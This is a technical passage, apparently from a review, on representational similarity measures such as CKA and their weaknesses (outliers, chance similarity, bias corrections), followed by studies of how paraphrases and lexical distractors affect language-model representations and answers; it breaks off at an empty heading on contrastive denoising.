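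Suppose each of three inputs has one feature, with values 1, 2 and 3 in the first set and 0, 3 and 3 in the second. Centring gives (−1, 0, 1) and (−2, 1, 1). The rows of K are (1, 0, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 1), and the rows of L are (4, −2, −2), (−2, 1, 1) and (−2, 1, 1). The products of matching entries add up to 9, and the squared entries add up to 4 for K and 36 for L, so CKA is 9/√(4 · 36), or 0.75. When each set has only one feature, linear CKA equals the squared correlation between the two features.

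Step 3 can use a different kernel instead of the inner product, in which case the centring applies to the tables K and L. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with linear and Gaussian kernels, and most later work uses the linear version.

CKA doesn't change if we rotate or reflect all the vectors in a set, multiply them all by the same number, or add the same vector to each, but it does change if we rescale coordinates separately. If two uncorrelated coordinates have the same variance, multiplying the first by 10 gives a CKA of about 0.71 between the old and new sets. Since the next layer's weights can undo such a rescaling, CKA can fall even when two networks compute the same function.

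Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately. They showed that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear change can't compare representations meaningfully when they have more dimensions than there are inputs. For example, if three inputs have linearly independent vectors in three dimensions, an invertible matrix can map them to any other three independent vectors, so the measure would treat all these arrangements as identical.

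### Movement and arrangement

In this example, 1,000 inputs each have one feature, with half at +1 and half at −1, and a classifier labels values above 0 positive. The table shows how four changes affect the points, linear CKA and the classifier's labels.

| Change | Median movement | Largest movement | Linear CKA | Labels that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 to every point | 5 | 5 | 1 | 50% |
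| Multiply every point by −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| Move one positive point to 1,000 | 0 | 999 | 0.004 | 0% |
| Move one positive point to −1 | 0 | 2 | 0.996 | 0.1% |

Adding the same vector to every representation leaves CKA at 1, because centring removes the shift. Appending the same irrelevant phrase to every text could have roughly this effect if it pushed all the representations in the same direction. Their positions relative to one another would be preserved, but a classifier with fixed weights could still give wrong labels.

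In the third row, only one point moves and the classes remain separable, yet CKA almost vanishes. If the point moves from 1 to t, the score is

CKA = (n − 1 + t)² / ( n · [ n − 1 + t² − (t − 1)²/n ] )

With n = 1,000, this gives 0.93 at t = 10, 0.11 at t = 100 and 0.004 at t = 1,000. As t grows without limit, CKA approaches 1/(n − 1), here about 0.001. This happens because the moved point's similarity to itself is about t², which eventually outweighs everything else in its table, whereas all entries in the original table are the same size.

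Using more inputs makes this worse because the limit falls as n grows. Outliers can also raise the score. If one point has the value 1,000 in both sets and the other 999 points have unrelated values of +1 and −1, CKA is about 0.998.

CKA's invariance to rotation is useful for comparing separate networks, whose coordinates are arbitrary. But clean and perturbed inputs pass through the same network, and its later layers have fixed weights. In the second row of the table, multiplying by −1 reverses every label, but CKA measures no change because the multiplication is a reflection. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) similarly note that treating rotated representations as equivalent makes no sense when the axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright".

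### Related measures

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, also compares two tables with one entry per pair of inputs. The entries are usually dissimilarities based on correlation or cosine, and a common final step is to correlate the two tables.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in each set such that the inputs' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds more pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Invertible linear changes don't affect this average, so CCA has the problem Kornblith and colleagues identified. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to directions that account for more of the representation.

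Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one set to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

minimum over rotations and reflections R of ‖B − RA‖²

If both sets are first centred and scaled to the same total size, the squared Procrustes distance runs from 0 to 2. It is also sensitive to outliers. Moving one point to 1,000 in the example above gives a squared distance of about 1.87.

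### Outliers and shifted groups in trained networks

The single outlier is a special case of a theorem by Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They take a centred set of representations, leave a subset S in place and move all the others by the same vector. As the length of that vector grows, linear CKA between the old set and the new one approaches

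ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) · √d

ρ is the share of points left in place, and d is the participation ratio, the measure of effective dimensionality that Salvatore and colleagues used for sets of images. In the outlier example, 999 of the 1,000 points stay in place, so ρ/(1 − ρ) is 999. The mean of those 999 points is −1/999, and the other two quantities are both 1. The limit is therefore 999 · (1/999)², or 1/999, as before.

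Davari and colleagues first tried this on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. The distances between points within each cube did not change, and the cubes remained separate, but CKA soon fell below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of about 0.11. CKA with a Gaussian kernel fell in the same way, except when the kernel's width was only a fifth of the median distance between points. A kernel that narrow responds only to very close neighbours, and Davari and colleagues found it less informative in general, as did Kornblith and colleagues.

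They then took a convolutional network's representations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs at the last layer before the output. A linear classifier labelled about 91% of them correctly. When they moved the representations of one class in a direction that didn't cross the classifier's boundaries, CKA between the original and moved sets quickly fell to around 0, although the classifier still labelled both with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single photograph's representation also lowered CKA drastically, but they had to move it much further.

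These changes were made by hand, but Davari and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn to produce almost any CKA values they chose. They retrained a network to match a target table of CKA scores between its layers, while penalising changes to its outputs. The original network's accuracy was 85.9%. It was 85.5% after they pushed the similarity between all layers towards its maximum, and 85.4% after they pushed it towards its minimum. They could also make the table of scores resemble a picture of a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracies of at least 85.3%. One retrained network learned to move part of a single class far away from everything else, which is the kind of shift the theorem describes, although the training objective did not specify it.

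This proves that neither CKA nor accuracy determines the other. It doesn't show that such shifts are common in ordinary networks, and Davari and colleagues say they may never occur in many applications. But the paper cites evidence that the problem can arise naturally. Earlier work found that the late layers of very large image networks have strikingly high CKA with each other, and a follow-up traced this to a few dominant inputs.

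Davari and colleagues also found high CKA between the early layers of a properly trained network, a network trained on random labels and an untrained network, even though their filters looked very different and were not equally useful for classification. These high scores may still be accurate, because CKA compares how representations are arranged, not how useful they are, and a layer of random filters can roughly preserve the distances between images.

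### Similarity by chance

Unrelated representations can also get a high CKA when features outnumber inputs. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly orthogonal and have nearly equal lengths, so their Gram matrix has large, similar values on the diagonal and small values elsewhere. Two unrelated sets of such vectors therefore have similar Gram matrices, which gives them a high CKA.

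Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite an approximation for the size of the effect. For two unrelated random sets with p features each and n inputs, it reduces to

CKA ≈ p / (p + n + 1)

| Inputs | 768 features | 4,096 features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

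The features of a trained network are correlated, which reduces its effective number of dimensions and usually makes the bias weaker than in the table. But a score of 0.8 on a thousand sentences still has to be compared with a baseline, and layers of different widths have different baselines.

Murphy and colleagues showed how this can mislead in practice. They compared image networks with recordings of brain activity from people viewing the same pictures. When they shuffled the recordings, so that each picture was paired with the response to a different one, ordinary CKA barely changed for one type of brain scan and didn't change at all for another. A high score was therefore not evidence that the network and the brain responded similarly to the same pictures.

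The standard correction removes each input's similarity to itself. Set the diagonals of the uncentred tables K and L to zero, and let rᵢ and sᵢ be the sums of their rows. The corrected estimate of HSIC is

[ Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (ΣK)(ΣL)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(Σ rᵢsᵢ)/(n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

The second and third terms do the centring. Debiased CKA, which uses this estimate in both the numerator and the denominator, can be negative. In Murphy and colleagues' tests, it was about zero for random and shuffled data, and slightly positive for one type of brain scan when the pictures were correctly paired.

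Removing the diagonal doesn't solve the outlier problem. In the example with 1,000 points, debiased CKA approaches about 0.045 rather than 0.001 as one point moves outward.

Debiased CKA can also be too low when the features are a sample, for example when electrodes record only a few hundred of the neurons in a brain region. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, derive the approximate size of the error. Two perfectly aligned representations with an underlying dimensionality of 300 would score about 0.4 with 200 neurons sampled from each. Their estimator corrects for sampling both inputs and neurons. The error from sampling neurons matters less for comparisons within one artificial network, where researchers can record every unit in a layer.

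*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, EPFL, 2026) examines how chance similarity bears on the prominent hypothesis that the representations of different networks converge as the networks become more capable, even if some process images and others process text. Larger networks are usually wider, which raises chance similarity when the number of inputs stays the same.

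They also tend to have more layers, and researchers often report the highest score over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304. If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean for 144 pairs and about 3.5 for 2,304. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real difference is probably smaller, but the highest chance score would still be greater for the deeper networks.

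The EPFL group corrects for this by shuffling the pairing of inputs many times and recomputing the final reported figure each time, repeating any search for the best pair of layers. Only the amount by which the real score exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores counts as similarity. After this calibration, CKA showed little tendency to rise with model size, but measures of whether two networks give an input the same nearest neighbours still showed significant agreement between image models and text models.

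Shuffling is a weak test for paraphrases, though. It shows only whether a sentence's representation is more closely related to that of its own paraphrase than to that of a random sentence's paraphrase. Even a representation that averages word vectors would usually pass, because most paraphrases share some words with the original.

### Comparing orderings instead of sizes

One way to limit the influence of outliers is to compare only the order of distances, not their size. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures that do this. The triplet similarity index (TSI) is the share of triplets of inputs A, B and C for which the same input, B or C, is closer to A in both sets of representations. The quadruplet index (QSI) compares the distance between A and B with the distance between C and D.

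If ties are rare, unrelated representations score about 0.5 on average, whatever the number of inputs or features. A TSI of 0.8 means the two sets agree on 80% of triplets.

The two indices can differ. For example, if four points lie at 0, 1, 100 and 102 and the last one moves to 101, each point's neighbours stay in the same order, so TSI is 1. But the distances within the two close pairs were 1 and 2, and are now both 1. QSI falls to 1/3 because two of the three ways of splitting the points into pairs no longer give the same comparison of distances.

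Moving a point can only affect the triplets that include it. When one point in 1,000 moves, 99.7% of triplets don't include it, so TSI stays at or above 0.997 however far the point goes. If 2% of the points move, TSI can't fall below about 0.94. Soares and colleagues tested this by moving 2% of a vision transformer's representations of CIFAR-10 images progressively further. CKA and two measures based on nearest neighbours eventually fell to nearly zero, while TSI and QSI stayed close to their guaranteed minimums.

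Estimating TSI also takes little compute. About 18,500 randomly chosen triplets are enough to get within 0.01 of the exact value with 95% probability, however many inputs there are.

Whether resistance to outliers is desirable depends on what caused the outliers. If a software fault corrupts the representation of one sentence in a thousand, a measure should still reflect the other 999. But if a harmless rewording moves one sentence's representation far away, that is the excessive sensitivity a robustness test is meant to detect, and TSI would still be at least 0.997. CKA might react strongly, but it wouldn't show which input was responsible, and a smaller jump that changed the label might hardly affect it, as in the last row of the table of four changes.

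Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, address estimation error instead. They report that neither CKA nor squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator, meaning one whose average over repeated samples equals the true value. One difficulty with CKA is that the score divides by a square root, so unbiased estimates of its components don't generally give an unbiased ratio. Chun and colleagues say that their corrected CKA is still slightly biased for this reason.

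Centred kernel distance (CKD) uses the same ingredients without dividing:

CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 HSIC(K, L)

CKA is the cosine between two centred tables of similarities, and CKD is the straight-line distance between them. In the example with three inputs, the sums were 4, 36 and 9, so the simple estimate of CKD² is (4 + 36 − 18)/9, or about 2.4.

Each term of CKD² has an unbiased estimator, so their sum does too. Xiong and colleagues prove a bound on the estimator's variance that shrinks as the numbers of inputs and sampled features grow. The rate doesn't depend on how many dimensions the inputs have, so photographs are not inherently harder than simple patterns. If there are far fewer inputs than sampled features, or the reverse, increasing the larger number hardly helps.

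Unlike CKA, CKD depends on scale. Doubling every vector in a set multiplies its Gram matrix by four, so the CKD between the original and doubled sets is large even though their CKA is still 1. This is inconvenient for comparing different networks, but it may be useful within one network, where a perturbation that doubles the length of every representation is a real change. An outlier can still dominate CKD, because its similarity to itself grows with the square of its distance from the mean. Xiong and colleagues don't claim that CKD is better than other measures and recommend using several together.

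### Whether the scores track behaviour

A change in a similarity score is more interesting if it goes with a change in what the network can do. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argue that a good measure should respond to changes that affect the network's behaviour (sensitivity) but not to those that don't (specificity).

They deleted directions from BERT's representations, starting with those in which the representations varied least. For each measure, the threshold for a noticeable change was the typical dissimilarity between copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. In the last layer, CKA didn't cross its threshold until 97% of the directions were gone. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained to detect positive or negative sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, where 50% is chance. Procrustes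 distance crossed its threshold when about 85% of the directions were gone and accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA when about 55% were gone and accuracy was about 75%.

CKA is insensitive to some changes because directions with large variance contribute so much to it. Suppose a set has two uncorrelated features, with typical sizes of 10 and 1. Deleting the smaller one lowers CKA with the original set from 1 to 0.99995, but the network may fail completely if a later layer relies on that feature. The dominant coordinates that distort cosines can affect CKA in the same way, unless they hardly vary between inputs.

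PWCCA had the opposite fault. It gave the seventh layers of two BERT models with different random initialisations a lower similarity score than it gave the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. Random differences between training runs therefore affected the score more than large differences in depth did.

Ding and colleagues then ran a more systematic test. From each collection of representations, they took the one with the highest accuracy on some task as a reference. They checked whether the representations that a measure rated as more dissimilar to the reference also had a larger accuracy gap from it. The table gives the rank correlations between dissimilarity and accuracy gap, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

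| What varied | Task | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer | Sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Random start and deleted directions | Sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Random seed in fine-tuning | Misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | Numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
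| Random start of an image network | Corrupted photographs | 0.060 | 0.041 | not computed |

The test in the third row is the closest to rewording. It uses pairs of sentences that share words although one doesn't follow from the other, and accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% across models that did equally well on ordinary sentences. Ding and colleagues computed the similarity scores on the ordinary sentences, so differences in how the models arranged those sentences partly predicted how they would handle the misleading ones. No measure was of much use in the last three rows, which include the test on corrupted photographs, the table's only test of robustness to perturbed images.

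All of these tests compare different models, layers or edited representations, rather than one model's representations of clean and perturbed inputs, so they support only a general caution. *ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark, covers many more similarity measures on image, language and graph networks, and no measure performs best in all of its tests.

There is also a theoretical reason not to expect a close match. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models from a broad family, which includes common language models, can have almost the same output probabilities, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and still have dissimilar representations. It also defines a stricter distance between outputs for which closeness does imply similar representations.

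The outlier example shows one way outputs can hide such a difference. Suppose a network turns the feature h into a probability of the positive label, 1/(1 + e^(−10h)). This probability is already close to its maximum at h = 1, so moving one point from 1 to 1,000 only raises its probability from 0.99995 to almost exactly 1. The other outputs don't change, but CKA falls to 0.004.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, reach a more optimistic conclusion for a narrower class of networks. They consider networks that solve a hard task with no more units than they need, and prove that if two such networks' final layers match up to a linear map, their earlier layers must match too, down to individual units. The results don't conflict, because Yamins and Nayebi assume that the final-layer representations match, which close output probabilities don't guarantee. Many trained networks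 have far more units than they need, and for them the theorem may allow much looser agreement.

Different outputs are more informative about two networks' representations than similar outputs are. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if the outputs differ, the representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference.

### Reporting a comparison of clean and perturbed inputs

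For a single network, the most direct evidence of robustness is how far each input's representation moved. The median, a high percentile and the maximum are all worth reporting, because the median can be 0 even when one input moves 999 units. Dividing these distances by the typical distance between unrelated inputs at the same layer shows whether they are large or small.

A set-level score then adds information about arrangement, but it is hard to interpret without knowing the number of inputs, the number of features, the kernel, the pooling method and whether the estimator is debiased. The number of inputs needed depends on the kernel. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between image models was stable with 10,000 images, while Gaussian CKA with a narrow width required 30,000. A study of a few hundred paraphrases should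 therefore at least resample its sentences and report how much the score varies.

Two quick checks would catch several of the failures above. The first is to recompute CKA without the few inputs that have the longest centred vectors, which shows whether those inputs determine the result. If they do, they should be examined before anyone discards them. The second is to see whether an ordinal measure supports the same conclusion. Reporting every layer, or choosing one in advance, also avoids inflating the result by picking the best score.

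Researchers should report these figures with the share of outputs that changed, and whether the inputs whose representations moved furthest were the ones whose outputs changed. For text, it also helps to compute the same scores between the original sentences and lexical distractors. If the paraphrases have a CKA of 0.95 with the originals and the distractors have 0.97, the 0.95 is no evidence that the representation tracks meaning.

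## Paraphrase tests on language-model representations

Lexical distractors matter just as much when comparing individual sentences. A high cosine similarity between a sentence and its paraphrase may only reflect shared words. Comparing the sentence with a distractor that shares its words but not its meaning can rule this out, while comparing it with random sentences can't.

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) is an early dataset of sentence pairs with nearly the same words. Only some of the pairs are paraphrases, since swapping two words can turn a flight from New York to Florida into a flight from Florida to New York. The dataset tests whether a classifier can tell which pairs match in meaning, but researchers can also use the pairs to test representations directly.

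### The triplet success rate

In their test with an anchor a, a paraphrase p and a lexical distractor d, Rizwan and colleagues scale each representation to length 1 and measure the Euclidean distance D between each pair. The triplet is a success if

D(a, p) < D(a, d) and D(a, p) < D(p, d)

The triplet success rate is the share of triplets that meet both conditions. For example, if the anchor, paraphrase and distractor lie in a plane at angles of 0°, 10° and 15°, the anchor is closer to the paraphrase than to the distractor, but the paraphrase is closer to the distractor (5° away) than to the anchor (10° away), so the triplet fails. Because both conditions must hold, the result is the same whichever of the two equivalent sentences serves as the anchor.

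If the three distances came in random order, the success rate would be one third, but a representation can do much worse. Averaged word vectors, for example, fail every triplet in which the distractor only reorders the anchor's words, as in the nurse and doctor example.

The rate depends only on the order of the distances, so a model can't raise it by giving all texts similar vectors. But the rate doesn't reflect the size of the margin, so a cosine of 0.951 for the paraphrase pair and 0.950 for both distractor pairs counts as a success. Dominant coordinates can also distort the order.

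### Names, attributes and relations

Rizwan's group tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each in a pretrained version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. They also tested two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, which are trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. They computed the success rate at every layer, with both mean pooling and last-token pooling.

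The triplets came from two datasets. One, CounterFact, consists of unfinished factual statements, and its distractors ask for the same kind of fact about someone or something else. For example, the anchor "Justin Fleming was originally from" has the paraphrase "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor "Andrew Durante is originally from". There were 25 triplets for each of 5,000 facts, or 125,000 tests in total.

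SugarCrepe++ supplied 4,752 triplets, each containing an image caption, a paraphrase and a distractor. The distractors replace an object, an attribute or a relation, or swap two objects or two attributes. For "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", the paraphrase is "The building contains the parked motorcycle" and the distractor puts the motorcycle outside.

Both embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact, but the example about Justin Fleming suggests that the test is fairly easy. The anchor shares three words with the paraphrase and two with the distractor, and the paraphrase and distractor share none, so even a program that only counted shared words would get it right.

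For the pretrained and instruction-tuned models, mean pooling clearly did better than last-token pooling on CounterFact. This may be because the last word's embedding remains a term in the residual stream at every layer, which makes last-token representations more similar when sentences end in the same word. In the same example, the anchor and the distractor both end in "from", while the paraphrase ends in "to".

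SugarCrepe++ was harder. In the motorcycle triplet, the distractor keeps six of the anchor's seven distinct words, while the paraphrase keeps only three. When the edit swaps two objects, the distractor can contain exactly the same words as the anchor. The pretrained and instruction-tuned models still failed often in their upper layers. The embedding models did best when the main object changed and much worse when only a relation or an attribute such as colour or size changed.

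Rizwan and colleagues suggest that similarity training rewards whichever difference is easiest to detect, usually a change of object or name. Jacobsen and colleagues made a similar argument about image classifiers.

Instruction tuning made almost no difference in the first half of each network, but in the second half, success rates rose faster in the instruction-tuned models than in the pretrained ones. The curves depended little on the instruction placed before the text. Across four versions of the prompt for one Gemma model, the distance correlation between curves, which is at most 1, averaged 0.993 with mean pooling and 0.78 with the last token.

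### Reading the tokens back

With mean pooling, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers before recovering. If it dipped because exact words stand out in those layers, the words should be easy to read from them. Rizwan's group tested this with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a representation.

Each probe predicted the input token from the token's hidden state at one layer. It multiplied the hidden state by a learned matrix, added a learned vector, and compared the result with the input vector of every token in the vocabulary using cosine similarity. Accuracy was very high in the earliest layers, lowest around the middle, partly recovered in later layers, and fell again near the output.

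The words were therefore hardest to read in the same layers where lexical distractors caused the most errors, so easy access to the exact words can't be causing the dip. But these probes detect only information that a linear map can recover, so wording could still influence the distances in a form the probes miss. Rizwan and colleagues acknowledge that probes don't establish a causal mechanism.

They also tested each layer on tasks from MTEB, a standard benchmark for text embeddings. Scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity also dipped in the middle layers, while reranking scores stayed flat and clustering generally improved with depth. The middle layers had made wording harder to extract without making meaning any easier to extract. Dominant coordinates are unlikely to fully explain the dips, because the classification tasks train a classifier on the representation, and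 the classifier can give those coordinates less weight.

### Are the middle layers the strongest or the weakest?

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, had come to a different conclusion, that a model's strongest representations lie in the intermediate layers where it compresses the text most. Prompt entropy measures this compression. For a text of T tokens, one takes the Gram matrix of the token vectors at a layer, divides it by the sum of its diagonal, and finds its eigenvalues μ:

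entropy = −(μ₁ log μ₁ + … + μ_T log μ_T)

Prompt entropy is 0 if all T token vectors lie along one line, and log T if they have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other.

Rizwan's group found the same overall pattern, in which entropy fell towards the middle of the network and then rose. But their models did poorly on meaning and made the most lexical errors between about 40% and 60% of the way through, around where entropy was lowest and began to rise. The best layers were usually among the last few.

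The two studies agree that the final layer is often not the best one to use. A model that peaks at 85% of its depth supports using an "intermediate" layer, since that can mean any layer before the last, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the most compressed layer is best. The studies used different models, and most of the tasks in the study by Skean's group have no lexical distractors, so some of the disagreement may come from what they measured.

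Rizwan's group also found a dip in KaLM, whose tokens can attend to both earlier and later tokens. KaLM's entropy stayed roughly constant with depth, so compression can't be the only cause of the dip.

Low entropy can arise because one token's vector is much longer than the rest, so it may not indicate that a layer has summarised the text. If a text has 20 tokens whose vectors are at right angles, and one vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, the entropy is about 0.02, compared with a maximum of about 3.0. If that token opens every text, the mean-pooled vectors of all texts will be almost the same, and the triplet test will depend on the small remaining differences. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dominant coordinates in older models respond strongly to the first position, so the comparison is worth repeating without the first token.

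### Effects on summary scores and edited models

Automatic scores for summaries often rely on representations. BERTScore matches each token in one text to the token in the other whose vector has the highest cosine similarity, then averages these similarities. BARTScore instead uses the average log-probability that a language model assigns to one text given the other.

For each of 500 documents, Rizwan's group had a language model write a distractor that reused the document's words but conveyed none of its content. BERTScore rated the distractor at least as highly as the real summary in 64% of cases, and BARTScore did so in 20%.

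This test was deliberately extreme. The writing model was told to use all of the document's words if possible, which no ordinary summariser would attempt, and to check for itself that readers couldn't guess the document's subject. The 64% therefore shows that BERTScore can rank shared wording above shared meaning, but not how often it misranks realistic summaries.

Shared wording also affected model editing, which changes a model's weights to replace one fact while leaving other answers alone. Rizwan's group made 2,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B with AlphaEdit, which protects a stored set of representations by keeping them in the null space of each weight change. This guarantee doesn't extend to representations outside the set.

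They then asked about unrelated facts, using prompts that either copied the wording of the edited prompt or avoided it. The most likely next token changed for 56.6% of the prompts with similar wording and 49.3% of those with different wording. Answers introduced by the edits appeared among the 50 most likely tokens for 8.5% of the prompts with similar wording and 4.3% of the others.

Side effects were more common on prompts with similar wording, but outputs for differently worded prompts also changed almost half the time, so most of the side effects have another cause. The test also measured only outputs, so it doesn't show that closeness between representations caused the increase.

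### How often rewording changes the answer

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often rewording a factual question turns a correct answer into a wrong one. They used a second model to reword questions that the first had answered correctly. A third model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether each new version had the same meaning as the original. They counted an error only if the rewording passed this check.

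The rewording model is a small version of Qwen2.5 trained in two stages. The first stage rewarded it for varying the wording while preserving the meaning, and the second added a reward when another small model answered the reworded question incorrectly. The table gives the share of questions a model first answered correctly but then got wrong after one rewording, and the share it got wrong for at least one of five rewordings.

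| Model | SimpleQuestions, one | SimpleQuestions, any of five | TruthfulQA, one | TruthfulQA, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% | 86.7% | 48.0% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.6% | 71.2% | 48.4% | 86.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.8% | 71.1% | 55.1% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 51.4% | 41.7% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 14.6% |

GPT-5 was much more stable than the others, although it still failed on about a quarter of the SimpleQuestions items when it had to answer five versions of each. DeepSeek-V3's errors were concentrated in certain questions. It failed at least once on 51.4% of questions, but would have done so on about 92% if each rewording had an independent 39.8% chance of error.

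These rates don't apply to ordinary conversation, because the instructions for rewording suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language, and the training was designed to find versions that cause mistakes.

The rates also count changes in only one direction. Qwen2.5-3B initially answered 21% of SimpleQuestions correctly. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, and a new wording can easily produce a different guess. A separate test of Qwen3-8B shows that rewording can also help. DeepSeek-V3 wrote up to eight versions of each question, and Qwen3-8B answered 21.6% of the individual versions correctly. It got at least one version right for 42.0% of questions, but every version right for only 5.7%.

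Special training helped the rewording model mostly by making it produce more valid paraphrases. Against Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, one rewording caused errors on 30.3% of questions before training and 45.5% after. The share of rewordings that passed the meaning check also rose, from 64.7% to 87.5%. Dividing the error rates by these shares gives roughly 47% errors per accepted rewording before training and 52% after. DeepSeek-V3, with no special training for the task, also reached about 52%.

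Rewording a request can change the form of a model's answer as well as its content. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, tested five compact models from 2025 on ParaConsist, a set of 150 requests with five variants each. When they reworded requests for a bare label or a single choice, only about 22% of the responses contained the correct label, and the rest were often conversational prose.

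These failures are a serious problem for software that expects an exact label, but they are weak evidence that the models misunderstood the content. For example, a response that calls a review "favourable" instead of "positive" would fail a search for the expected word. The type of task predicted these failures better than the choice of model did. Measuring the effect of rewording requires comparing the 22% with the rate for the original wording.

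*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 dilemmas about whether to protect a living subject or something else first, and found no statistically reliable change in how often four models chose the living subject. But that rate can stay the same even when individual answers change in both directions.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave the same yes-or-no moral verdict to both phrasings in 9 or 10 of 10 paraphrase pairs. With so few pairs, the uncertainty is about 20 percentage points either way. A yes-or-no verdict also has less room to vary than the name of a person or place.

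### Faulty paraphrases

If a rewording accidentally changes the question, a correct answer to the new question looks like a model failure. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), human annotators accepted between 33.4% and 92.1% of automatically written paraphrases, depending on the type of edit and the model that wrote them. They rejected some for sounding unrealistic rather than for changing the meaning.

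Yu and colleagues made the most thorough check. Their main judge accepted 87.5% of single rewordings on TruthfulQA, and two other language models accepted 83.7% and 85.8%. At least three graduate students assessed each rewording of 100 sampled questions and accepted 83% by majority vote. These rates are similar, but the judges may not have accepted the same rewordings.

Even a few wrongly accepted rewordings matter when few answers change. If the judge wrongly accepts 4 in every 100 rewordings, and the model is marked wrong on all four for correctly answering a different question, these cases would account for most of GPT-5's 6.2% error rate on TruthfulQA but less than a tenth of Qwen2.5-3B's 48.0%. The main judge and the human annotators differ by about that much, though a sample of 100 questions is too small to establish the difference.

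The paraphrases in the other studies are less certain to preserve meaning. Liu and Meng say their variants preserve content, but some expand the request, which makes a change in meaning more likely. If an expanded version weakens the instruction to reply with a label, a reply in prose is reasonable. Rizwan and colleagues excluded CounterFact prompts that only hint at a fact, such as one about restaurants near a university when the fact is the university's location. For the rest, they relied on paraphrases from existing datasets, including some written by language models. Faulty paraphrases among these would lower the success rate even if the representation tracked meaning perfectly.

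### Training on paraphrases and on shifted embeddings

The most direct remedy is to train on rewordings. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on reworded SimpleQuestions items paired with the correct answers, and tested it on new items reworded by DeepSeek-V3. The share of questions it answered correctly in every version rose from 5.7% to 18.3%, while the share it answered correctly in at least one version fell from 42.0% to 36.0%. On PopQA, a dataset not used in training, the share it answered correctly in every version rose from 6.1% to 10.6%.

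The model became more consistent, but not simply by gaining knowledge. Part of the improvement may come from practice with this kind of question. Comparing the model with one fine-tuned on the original wording would test this.

Written paraphrases cover only the rewordings that someone has thought to generate. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, instead search for damaging changes among the model's internal vectors. Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing, alternates between two loops:

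1. With the model's weights fixed, the inner loop learns a shift in embedding space that makes a good answer less likely. A penalty, whose strength adjusts during training, discourages shifts that change the meaning.
2. With the shift in place, the outer loop updates the model's weights so that it produces the good answer anyway.

This is adversarial training with the pixel changes replaced by shifts in embedding space. Embeddings are continuous, so the search for a shift can follow gradients, which it can't do directly when choosing words. The learned shift may not match any sentence a person could write.

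On RobustAlpaca, which scores a model by its worst response across several wordings of a request, the method improved the win rate against a reference model by a modest 0.5 to 4 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. The benchmark tests only for excessive sensitivity to wording, because it has no near-identical requests that need different answers.

Without such distractors, the method could fail in the same way as the digit classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues found had been trained against changes that were too large. If the permitted shifts reach the representation of a different question, the outer loop trains the model to give that question the original question's answer. The penalty on changes in meaning is meant to prevent this, but it works only if its measure of meaning separates a sentence from its lexical distractors, and the embedding models had trouble doing this on SugarCrepe++.

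### Contrastive denoising

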